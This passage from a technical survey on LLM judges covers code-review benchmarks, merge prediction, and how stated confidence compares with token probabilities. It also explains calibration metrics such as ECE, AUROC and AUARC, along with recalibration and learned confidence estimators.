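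They also read the history of 30 randomly chosen pull requests that maintainers never merged. In 20, someone had documented a technical concern, and in 15 of those the concern applied to the version in the benchmark and a judge could have seen evidence for it. So about half of the labels from never-merged pull requests may not rest on a visible fault, but these pull requests account for only 18% of the unaccepted versions.

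The other 82% are earlier versions of merged pull requests. Removing the 799 doesn't test whether the labels on these earlier versions are fair. Some of them may have been good enough to merge even before a later revision improved them.

Judges can also reject a contribution correctly for the wrong reason. Among 12 correct rejections at Stage 3, three from each of four judges, Codex identified the reviewers' concern in two cases and part of it in the third, while Claude Code identified part of it in all three. The reasons DeepSeek and Goedel gave were unrelated to the documented concerns or unsupported by them. The sample is tiny, but like the AUROCs, it suggests that the agents' scores contain some real information about the code.

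Even maintainers don't fully agree with past decisions to merge. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed patches by AI agents and by people, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. On average they considered these 47 patches about 90% of the way to being fit to merge, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Reviewing old versions of the code without the projects' automatic checks may also have added to the disagreement.

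If Mathlib's labels are similarly noisy, no judge could come close to an AUROC of 1, but the 68% alone doesn't determine the limit. For a reviewer who only accepts or rejects, AUROC equals the mean of the recalls on the two classes. A reviewer who accepts 68% of the accepted versions and wrongly accepts 20% of the others has an AUROC of (0.68 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.74. If the reviewer wrongly accepts 40% of the others, the AUROC falls to 0.64, slightly below Claude Code's 0.662. Nobody has measured the rate of wrong acceptances for Mathlib. Xie and colleagues leave testing Mathlib experts on the same evidence to future work, so it is still unclear how far the agents are from human performance.

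### Predicting merges with more information

Models with other information can reach much higher AUROCs. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, fitted logistic regressions to 40,214 pull requests from AIDev, a dataset of contributions by people and coding agents to many projects. The regressions predicted whether a pull request was merged with an AUROC of 0.878 for human contributions and 0.960 for agent contributions.

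None of the 64 features in the regressions required a judgment about whether the code was good. Twenty-six of them, such as the number of comments, describe reviews and discussion, which MathlibPR withholds. The features describing the submitter matter most, accounting for 69% of the explanatory power in the model for human contributions and 76% in the model for agent contributions. One of these features records whether the submitter was also the person who merged the pull request. When this was the case, the odds of a merge were about 219 times higher for human contributions and 5,419 times higher for agent contributions.

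That feature nearly reveals the outcome, because someone who merges their own work has already decided to accept it. It is also unavailable when a pull request arrives, and in Mathlib it would be of little use even afterwards, because a bot does the merging. MathlibPR also instructs judges, in its prompts, to ignore the author's identity.

The 0.960 also combines very different results. Separate regressions for each agent had AUROCs from 0.775 for GitHub Copilot to 0.997 for OpenAI Codex, which here wrote the code rather than judging it. Codex submitted 65% of the agents' pull requests, so it strongly influences the combined figure. Yoshioka and colleagues describe their models as well calibrated because the Brier scores are low, at 0.119 and 0.073. But with discrimination this strong, even somewhat miscalibrated probabilities would be expected to give low Brier scores.

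A fairer comparison uses only what a maintainer can see when a pull request arrives. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* did this with AIDev data, using features such as description length, change size and project popularity. Its best AUROC was 0.676. The same paper cites an earlier study whose AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.77 without features that change after submission. Much of the apparent success in predicting merges therefore comes from information that isn't available at submission.

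Accuracy on verdicts can mislead when one label dominates. In that study, the best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for merged pull requests, was 0.958. Always predicting a merge scored 0.957, because projects merged about 92% of the pull requests.

The AUROC of 0.676 is close to Claude Code's 0.662 on its valid outputs, although the features behind the 0.676 describe the code only by its size and file types. The two scores come from different benchmarks, so their similarity doesn't show that Claude Code learned nothing from reading the code. AIDev covers many projects with different acceptance rates, so a project's popularity or programming language can help rank pull requests. MathlibPR covers one project, so those features are the same for every version and a judge has to find differences in the contributions themselves.

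## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

MathlibPR's judges wrote their scores as text. Four of them are open models, so an evaluator who runs them could also compute a score from their token probabilities. That score might differ between two versions that both received a written 0.80. Whether it is better than the written score depends on how the evaluator combines the token probabilities, what text comes before them and which metric matters.

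### How to compute an estimate

The simplest estimate is the probability of the verdict token, such as the 0.72 that a model put on "yes" in an earlier example. Models often spread probability over spellings such as "yes" and "Yes", so the evaluator should first add up their probabilities. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) does this for the spellings among the 20 most probable tokens.

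The normalised probability, which was 0.80 in that example, divides this by the total for the allowed answers. The same calculation works when the judge picks the better of two responses:

P(A is better) = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

A judge may favour whichever response comes first, so Wang and colleagues, in their study of judgment distributions, show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If version 3 of a pull request gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when second, its average is 0.70.

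The meaning of a token probability depends on the question. The probability of "yes" in response to "Is this change ready to merge?" is a score for the positive label. In a method called p(True), the model receives an answer it gave earlier and labels it true or false. The normalised probability of "True" is the model's confidence in that answer.

Answers often have several tokens. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but this shrinks as the text gets longer. The length-normalised probability corrects for that with a geometric mean:

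c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

Taking the geometric mean of token probabilities suits free-form answers but can distort the scores of a fixed set of verdicts. Suppose a judge must output either "merge-ready" (two tokens) or "not merge-ready" (three tokens). It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first token of each label, and the remaining tokens then follow with certainty. Each label has a probability of 0.5, which is the product of its token probabilities, but the geometric means are 0.71 and 0.79. The product is therefore the right choice for fixed labels.

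For grades, the evaluator can take the expected value, which weights each grade by its probability:

expected grade = Σ k × P(k)

The probabilities must first be normalised so that they sum to 1 over the allowed grades. Suppose a judge grades versions 2 and 3 of the running example from 1 to 5:

| Version | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most probable grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
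| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |

For version 2, the sum is 0.10 + 0.75 + 2.40 + 0.50 = 3.75. Versions 2 and 3 both have a written grade of 4, but version 3 has the higher expected grade. Rescaling the expected grades to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.69 and 0.80, which are still grades rather than probabilities of acceptance.

### What reasoning does to the spread

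Wang and colleagues tested expected grades on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Judges graded each response from 1 to 9. The results are within-item pairwise accuracies, with ties counted as half correct. When GPT-4o graded without reasoning first, its most probable grades were 84.0% accurate and its expected grades were 88.0% accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.2% and 79.3%. Across all judges, datasets and formats, the expected value did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

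Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain from using expected grades came from pairs where its most probable grades tied. These were 17% of pairs, and the expected grades ranked 72% of them correctly. Counting each tie as half correct would have scored 50%, so the expected grades added 0.17 × 22 ≈ 3.7 percentage points to overall accuracy. A finer scale of 99 grades did not reduce ties, as the most probable grades tied on 20% of pairs and their accuracy fell to 81.7%.

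When the judges wrote a brief explanation before grading, their grade distributions became much narrower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. When GPT-4o compared two responses directly, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so it put almost all its probability on one verdict nearly every time.

When a judge model could argue for either verdict, its verdict probabilities reflect that uncertainty before it starts reasoning. Once it has written an argument for one side, the probability of the matching verdict is close to 1.

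The narrower distributions made expected grades less useful, and GPT-4o's gain from using them fell from 4.0 to 2.3 points. But dropping the explanation can hurt performance. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one set of direct comparisons when it had to answer without reasoning.

A newer model, Qwen3-32B, shows the same problem. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tests it on four classification tasks with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning, the second-order AUROC of the label's token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance. The AUROC of stated confidence hardly changed, from 0.661 to 0.659.

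### Early comparisons

The case for stated confidence goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al.), which tested five chatbots trained on human feedback. On trivia questions, GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.024 with stated confidence and 0.078 with the model's own answer probabilities. On science questions, the errors were 0.201 and 0.219. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, the error on the science questions fell to 0.056.

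The researchers estimated those answer probabilities by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer, because most of the models didn't expose token probabilities. One exception to the result was Claude 1 on the science questions, where its stated confidence had a higher calibration error (0.265) than its answer probabilities (0.216).

Later studies disagreed, according to the review in Kim and Kang. Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities worked better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among repeated answers worked better than stated confidence.

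### The same answer after a different prompt

Kim and Kang show that part of the disagreement could come from the text before the answer. They had five open models answer questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave a short guess and a probability that it was right. They then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and computed the guess's length-normalised probability after different prompts.

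| Text before the answer | Mean token-based confidence | AUROC, token-based | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| the same, with "Answer:" as the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

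After the bare question, stated confidence is clearly better than the token-based estimate at separating right answers from wrong ones, but after the original prompt the token-based estimate is better on average. The better signal changed with the prompt in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of these the confidence intervals showed a clear difference under both prompts.

The instruction to give a short guess accounts for most of the change. Also asking for a stated probability made almost no difference to AUROC. Given only a question, a chatbot may well answer in a full sentence, so a bare "Paris" can have a low token probability even if the model would almost always name Paris. The token probability then partly measures how well the answer's form fits the prompt.

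Average ECE was nearly the same after the bare question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308), but the direction of the error reversed. Token-based confidence was below accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

Judges usually choose from a few fixed verdicts, which leaves less room for differences in form. In the closest test, models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. Changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap between the two signals by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. ECE changed little for four of the models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it changed by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. Even with fixed verdicts, it is safest to read token probabilities from the prompt that the judge actually uses.

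### Confidence in someone else's answer

A second experiment by Kim and Kang is just as relevant, because a judge normally assesses work it did not write. They put an answer they had chosen where the model's guess would go and let the model write only the probability.

On average, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer received more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%, which is a pairwise accuracy of 55% with ties counted as half. The models gave the correct answer to a different question an average confidence of only 0.183, so they could reject obviously wrong answers.

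An answer's wording affected confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the dataset's standard form of the answer received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both were right. When a model had originally answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one. A threshold that works for a model's confidence in its own answers may therefore fail when the same model checks other people's work.

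### Few distinct values, and how to join the points

Because judges write few distinct numbers, evaluators have few thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, a set of film reviews that models classify as positive or negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values and stated a confidence of exactly 95% in more than half of cases. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of cases gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave an accuracy of 98.7%.

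Their remedy is to weight the written digits by their token probabilities:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose a model writes 95. For the tens digit, it assigned a probability of 0.8 to 9 and 0.2 to 8. For the units digit, it assigned 0.7 to 5 and 0.3 to 0. The weighted confidence is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.7 × 5 = 91.5. This is an approximation, because the units probabilities apply only when the tens digit is 9. The formula also assumes that each digit is a separate token, which is not true of every model.

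On SST-2, the weighting produced 630 distinct values and cut the rejection rate needed for 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%. The table shows averages over all four datasets. AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining cases as the system rejects more of the least confident ones. Cost is relative to asking only for the label.

| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | Cost |
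|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | not reported | 0.652 | 1.0 |
| agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| stated | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| stated, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | not reported | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| stated, mean of four replies | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
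| stated, for the two best guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3 |

Weighting the digits improves AUROC only slightly and leaves ECE almost unchanged, so its main benefit is a finer choice of thresholds. Asking for two guesses gives the best AUROC and ECE in the table and doesn't need token probabilities. Random numbers have a lower ECE than every other method except asking for two guesses, so a low ECE in this range doesn't show that the confidence is useful.

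The two AUARC columns differ because of how the evaluator joins the points of the curve. Suppose a judge states 95% confidence for every verdict and is right 70% of the time. The evaluator can then only keep every verdict, with an accuracy of 0.70, or reject every verdict, where accuracy is set to 1 by convention. A straight line between these two points gives an area of 0.85. A step curve holds accuracy at 0.70 until the next real threshold, which gives an area of 0.70. Rejecting verdicts at random would also leave accuracy at about 0.70, so the straight-line figure overstates how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

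The effect is large enough to reverse the ranking. The result for random numbers suggests that the model was right about 65% of the time. With straight lines, a constant confidence would then score roughly (0.65 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.83, higher than every method in the table. Agreement among four answers ranks first with straight lines but last among the established methods with steps, probably because the four answers were usually identical.

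Evaluators should use steps for the accuracy-rejection curve but straight lines for the ROC curve, because straight lines give half credit to ties between a positive and a negative case. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe steps as the default for AUROC too, but steps match the usual definition of AUROC only when there are no such ties.

### Results for judges and graders

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared the two signals on a task close to judging. Seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, decided whether students' answers met a requirement in a marking scheme. The data came from RiceChem, which has long chemistry answers, and from SciEntsBank and Beetle, which have short science answers. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. These are the averages for the four largest models, with second-order AUROC:

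| Dataset | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Share automated at 10% error, stated | Share automated at 10% error, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.612 | 0.644 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank | 0.121 | 0.215 | 0.639 | 0.657 | 31.0% | 19.8% |
| Beetle | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.635 | 0.618 | 16.6% | 1.2% |

Stated confidence has lower ECE than token probability on all three datasets, but lower AUROC on two of them. For the three smaller models, stated confidence is better on both metrics on every dataset.

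The large models' token probabilities were almost always near 1. On each dataset, their accuracy and ECE add up to more than 99%, and this sum equals their mean confidence if they were overconfident in every bin. With confidence this high, the ECE is close to the error rate. AUROC can still be above 0.5, because it also depends on tiny differences, such as between 0.9990 and 0.9999.

The last two columns show how many verdicts a teacher could accept without review while keeping the error rate among them at 10%. Stated confidence does better here even where its AUROC is lower, because this use depends on the most confident verdicts, whereas AUROC covers all thresholds. Part of stated confidence's advantage in ECE comes from how the study converted ratings. It turned a rating of c into (c − 1)/9, so an 8 became 0.78 instead of 0.80, but that difference is small compared with ECE gaps of about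 0.10.

Landesberg tested the signals on direct comparisons of 490 pairs of responses. The judge either stated the probability that response A was better or chose between the two, in which case the probability came from the token probabilities of "A" and "B".

| Range of probabilities | Mean stated | A actually better | Mean from tokens | A actually better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
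| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean gap over the five bins is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These means weight every bin equally, whereas ECE weights each bin by the number of pairs in it. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps are large, so their ECE would probably be higher than 0.27. The share of pairs in which A was better rises more steadily with the stated probability than with the token probability, which suggests that stated probabilities also rank the pairs better, though Landesberg reports no AUROC for this test.

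Landesberg also had the judge rate its confidence from 1 to 5 but reports no calibration result for those ratings. The doubts about which model served as the judge in that paper also apply here, especially since GPT-5 models may not provide token probabilities.

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images. On the first three benchmarks, token probabilities had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all seven models. On one of them, MMStar, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.740 with token probabilities and 0.590 with stated confidence. Its stated confidence was better calibrated, however, with an ECE of 0.217 compared with 0.284 for token probabilities. Stated confidence was also better calibrated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all three benchmarks, while token probabilities were usually better calibrated for the open models.

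The study's design favoured token probabilities because the models answered with a single option and no long reasoning, and a reply without a readable confidence counted as 50%. On MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark, stated confidence ranked most of the open models' answers better than token probabilities did.

### Averaging over the whole response

Even if the verdict token's probability is nearly always close to 1, the probabilities of the reasoning tokens before it might still reflect uncertainty. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models on three sets of mathematics problems. They computed the mean token probability over either the final answer alone or the whole response, including the reasoning.

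The token probability of the answer alone was of little use as a measure of confidence. For both Qwen models, its ECE matched the error rate to within 0.001 on every dataset, so the models must have given every answer a probability close to 1. The mean token probability over the whole response had a lower ECE than the answer alone for all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Token probabilities also tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one.

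Ma and colleagues conclude that calibrated confidence comes from adding up these small differences. Their results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest a less favourable reading:

| Problems | Accuracy | ECE, whole response | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 82.0% | 0.068 | 88.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.124 | 89.9% |
| GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.636 | 89.4% |

If the model was overconfident in every bin, the last column is its mean confidence, which stays at about 89% while accuracy falls from 82% to 26%. The low ECE on SVAMP would then be mostly because accuracy there happens to be close to 89%. The DeepSeek model's results follow the same pattern. The mean over the response may still help rank answers to problems of similar difficulty, but it is not the probability that an answer is right.

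The same Llama model's p(True) adapted better to the harder dataset. Its ECE of 0.251 on GSMHard means that its average p(True) was at most 51%, compared with at least 72% on GSM8K. But this doesn't hold for every model, since the DeepSeek model's p(True) had an ECE of 0.634 on GSMHard. Adding the p(True) question to the end of the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, reduced token processing by 88% and gave about the same calibration.

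*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, has a nearly identical abstract. It is probably another version of the same study, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

### Access to token probabilities

Evaluators who run an open model on their own hardware can read the full distribution of token probabilities. Access through commercial services varies, and published accounts conflict. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as interfaces that don't return token probabilities, and they had none for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Bedrock. But Wang and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both used token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. These two studies and the GPT-5 error message from OpenAI's forum suggest that access at OpenAI depends on the model.

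A provider can withdraw access to token probabilities when it releases a new model. The surest way to check is to send a test request to the exact model and interface the evaluator plans to use. Even with access, the service may return only the few most probable tokens. If "no" is not among them, its probability can't be higher than that of the least probable token returned, and this limit is often enough for a good approximation.

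### Which signal to use

An evaluator who needs a probability and has no labelled cases should usually prefer stated confidence to token probabilities, at least for a post-trained judge. Stated confidence was closer to the observed frequencies in both studies of judging above, but an ECE of 0.12 to 0.16 is still too large for many decisions. If the judge can name alternatives, asking it for a probability for each improves the estimate with little extra effort.

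Token probabilities are most useful for breaking ties between candidates. If the judge can grade well without reasoning first, the expected grade is a good choice. If it needs to reason, its verdict token will likely have a probability close to 1 whatever the quality of the work. Weighting the digits of the written score may then work better, but Merdjanovska and colleagues report results for that method only when the judge doesn't reason first.

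Neither stated confidence nor token probability has proved better in general. The studies use "token probability" for different quantities, from the probability of a single letter to an average over a page of reasoning, and which signal does better depends on the prompt, the model and the metric. Some ECE comparisons mainly reflect how far each signal's typical value is from the model's accuracy on that dataset. Recalibration can correct this gap, so a signal with a poor ECE may still be the better one to start from.

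Comparing stated confidence with token probability fairly for a particular judge takes a few hundred labelled cases. The evaluator should keep the verdicts fixed, take both numbers from the same reply, and compute ECE, AUROC and within-item accuracy for each, resampling whole items to get the intervals. In the comparisons above, only Wang and colleagues measured how well judges ranked real candidates for the same prompt, and they compared two ways of reading a grade rather than stated confidence with token probability.

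## What recalibration, repeated sampling and training change

Recalibration can make a judge's scores match observed frequencies, but it can't separate versions 2 and 3 of the running example. Both score 0.80, so any function of the score gives them the same new value. Other remedies can break that tie but may still leave the scores as badly calibrated as before. The right remedy depends on whether the evaluator needs better calibration, a higher pooled AUROC or better accuracy within an item.

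### Which changes can move which metric

AUROC and within-item accuracy depend only on the order of the scores and on which of them tie. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves both, so it can change calibration but not AUROC or within-item accuracy.

In the twenty-case example, recalibration replaces each score with its group's acceptance rate, so 0.95 becomes 0.70 and 0.70 becomes 0.60. This lowers the ECE from 0.175 to 0. AUROC stays at 0.555 because no pair of changes switches order. The ECE of 0 is too optimistic because it was measured on the same twenty changes used to set the new scores. Even if the true acceptance rates were 70% and 60%, the ECE on twenty new changes would average about 0.12 by chance.

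A function with flat stretches gives different scores the same new value, which creates ties. Mapping both 0.95 and 0.70 to 0.65 would also bring the ECE to 0, but every pair would tie and AUROC would fall to 0.5. A flat stretch can raise or lower a ranking metric, because turning a win into a tie subtracts half a point and turning a loss into a tie adds half a point.

Applying a different strictly increasing function to each item's scores, like adding a constant to all the scores of one item, can change pooled AUROC but never the order within an item. If an evaluator recalibrates each project separately in this way, pull requests from different projects may change places in a queue, but the versions of any one pull request keep their order.

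| Change to the scores | Calibration | Pooled AUROC | Within-item accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| one strictly increasing function | can change | stays the same | stays the same |
| one increasing function with flat stretches | can change | can change through ties | can change through ties |
| a constant for each item | can change | can change | stays the same |
| new information about each candidate | can change | can change | can change |

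The first row holds for the score but not for a confidence that the evaluator derives from it. Scores of 0.90 and 0.20 imply confidences of 0.90 in "accepted" and 0.80 in "not accepted". The base-rate correction from the Mathlib example changes these scores to 0.78 and 0.09, which imply confidences of 0.78 and 0.91. The scores keep their order but the confidences reverse theirs, so the second-order AUROC can change.

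### Recalibration: a new scale for the same ranking

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

new score = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Here logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns log odds back into a probability. The evaluator chooses the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. A value of a between 0 and 1 makes the scores less extreme, and b shifts them all up or down. In the twenty-case example, a ≈ 0.21 and b ≈ 0.23 reproduce the mapping above and would turn a score of 0.80 into 0.63. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, which leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. The base-rate correction is the special case with a = 1.

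Isotonic regression assumes only that the positive share does not fall as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scored group has the lower share. For the earlier judge, all the changes scored 0.81 were accepted but only 70% of those scored 0.89 were, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both 0.85. On the data used for fitting, merging never lowers AUROC, and here it raises it from 0.21 to 0.5. On new data it can lower AUROC, because the two groups may have been in the wrong order only by chance, and merging them then removes a real difference.

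Landesberg tested recalibration on the five judges that scored responses to 500 prompts. Isotonic recalibration raised the overall correlation with the labels by about 23% on average, but recovery, the share of the possible improvement that picking by score achieves, fell by 0.3 percentage points. Correlation can rise without any change in the order of the scores because it also depends on their spacing. Someone who used correlation to check a judge before and after recalibration would see a clear improvement even though the picks stayed the same.

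Adding response length to the recalibration raised recovery by 2.6 points, because two responses with the same score usually differ in length, which breaks the tie. Accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg concludes that breaking ties by length did not favor the better response. But recovery already assumes that ties are broken at random, so uninformative tie-breaks would not change it on average. The small gain suggests that either length carried a little information or the difference was chance.

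### Recalibrating with labels from another task

Labelled answers are often available for one task but not for another. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a recalibration fitted on one task works on another, across eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and code. Their eight main judges, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, wrote a probability that an answer was correct. For each ordered pair of tasks, the researchers fitted a recalibration function on 24 labelled answers from the first task and tested it on 24 from the second. They also fitted one on 16 labelled answers from the second task. The raw probabilities had a mean Brier score of 0.414 and an AUROC of 0.611.

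| Method | Labels from | Brier score | Cases where it did harm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | one other task | 0.362 | 34% | 0.588 |
| isotonic regression | one other task | 0.336 | 33% | 0.589 |
| temperature scaling | one other task | 0.267 | 13% | 0.611 |
| temperature scaling | all seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% | 0.611 |
| Platt scaling | the same task | 0.278 | 12% | 0.599 |
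| temperature scaling | the same task | 0.243 | 9% | 0.611 |

"Harm" means that the Brier score on the new task was worse than without recalibration. Platt scaling probably transfers worse because b also reflects the first task's base rate. On tasks where nearly all answers were right or nearly all were wrong, the fitted curve could become almost flat, as it did in a fifth of the Platt fits. These nearly flat curves also explain why AUROC fell.

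All the methods improved the average Brier score, but only the last one beat 0.25, the score a judge would get by always writing 0.50. Much of the improvement therefore came from making very overconfident scores less extreme.

Recalibration fitted on another task can harm better judges more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232, which Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened by 0.052 on average. Fitting the same curve on 16 labels from the new task improved the score by 0.052 and did not worsen it in any of the 56 transfers. These figures come from only one judge, but four open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

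The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two tasks is a poor guide to which transfers are unsafe. It correlated with the harm from Platt scaling at only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and at 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test that can prove a transfer has failed, but with 1,024 labels per task it detected only 13% of the failures. Even a small number of labels is therefore better used to fit a new temperature.

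Recalibration also changes how many answers a fixed threshold accepts. When the researchers accepted every answer scored at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised their measure of decision cost from 0.51 to 0.73. The scores ranked the answers as well as before, but the threshold now fell higher in the ranking.

### Estimators that learn from more than the score

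A method can improve AUROC only if it adds information that the written number lacks. Weighting the digits by their token probabilities does this, as does dividing an answer's confidence by the total confidence for rival answers. A third option is to train a small model on the judge's internal states.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* trained linear probes on the internal activity of judges at the last token of their output, to predict the probability that the verdict is correct. The training minimised the Brier score on part of a dataset of about 23,000 labelled response pairs, and activity from the middle layers worked best. The judge itself did not change. The tests used two benchmarks that were not part of the training:

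| Judge | JudgeBench ECE, stated | JudgeBench ECE, probe | RewardBench ECE, stated | RewardBench ECE, probe | JudgeBench AUROC, stated | JudgeBench AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.019 | 0.192 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

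The second-order AUROCs barely changed, except for Llama 8B, whose stated confidence was slightly worse than chance. For the other judges, the probe mainly improved the scale of the confidence scores on JudgeBench, which recalibration might also have done. The study compared the probe with raw stated confidence and with agreement among repeated verdicts, neither of which used the labels, so it doesn't show how much the internal activity added.

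On RewardBench the probes did worse than stated confidence for all four judges. According to the study, the judges are more accurate there, so their usual high confidence happens to fit, while the probes' estimates are too low. Recalibration has the same problem transferring between tasks. A probe also needs access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial judges, but it needs only one run of the judge per case.

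*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* trains an estimator for ranking directly. Each training example pairs a verdict that agreed with the human label with one that disagreed. The estimator incurs a loss unless it gives the first verdict more confidence than the second by at least a margin γ:

loss = 1 if C(agreed) < C(disagreed) + γ, otherwise 0

With a margin of γ = 0.1, confidences of 0.72 and 0.65 count as an error even though they are in the right order, because they differ by less than 0.1. A mathematical bound in the paper shows that a larger margin makes the order more likely to hold on new cases, but that noisy data may not allow such a clear separation. The training therefore adjusts γ as it goes, using a smooth version of this loss.

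The estimator's input is a list of the judge's own token probabilities for the first response, each from a prompt with a different set of example preferences. The examples come from five simulated annotators with five preferences each. Taken literally, the paper's definition uses every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples, which is 5 × 31 = 155 prompts for every comparison. A simpler baseline, called simulated annotators, averages the probabilities over the five full sets. These are the second-order AUROCs with Mistral-7B as the judge:

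| Dataset | Stated | Token probability | Simulated annotators | Learned, no margin | Learned, adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.523 | 0.526 | 0.600 | 0.615 | 0.681 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.713 |
| TL;DR | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.608 | 0.641 |

Unlike the probes, this estimator clearly improves the ranking, though it had about 3,000 labelled examples from the same dataset. Its output is not a calibrated probability, because the ranking loss depends only on differences between confidences and nothing matches them to observed frequencies.

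The evaluator still has to fit a threshold. The paper used 500 labelled cases to fit it, aiming for 85% agreement with humans among the accepted verdicts. The method is meant to reach that target in at least 90% of runs. With one sequence of three judges, it reached the target in 94.8% of runs on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF. With another sequence, it reached the target in fewer than 90% of runs on all four datasets. The baselines mostly did worse, so the new estimator helps, but the guarantee depends on an assumption that real data can violate.

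### Training the model to state better numbers

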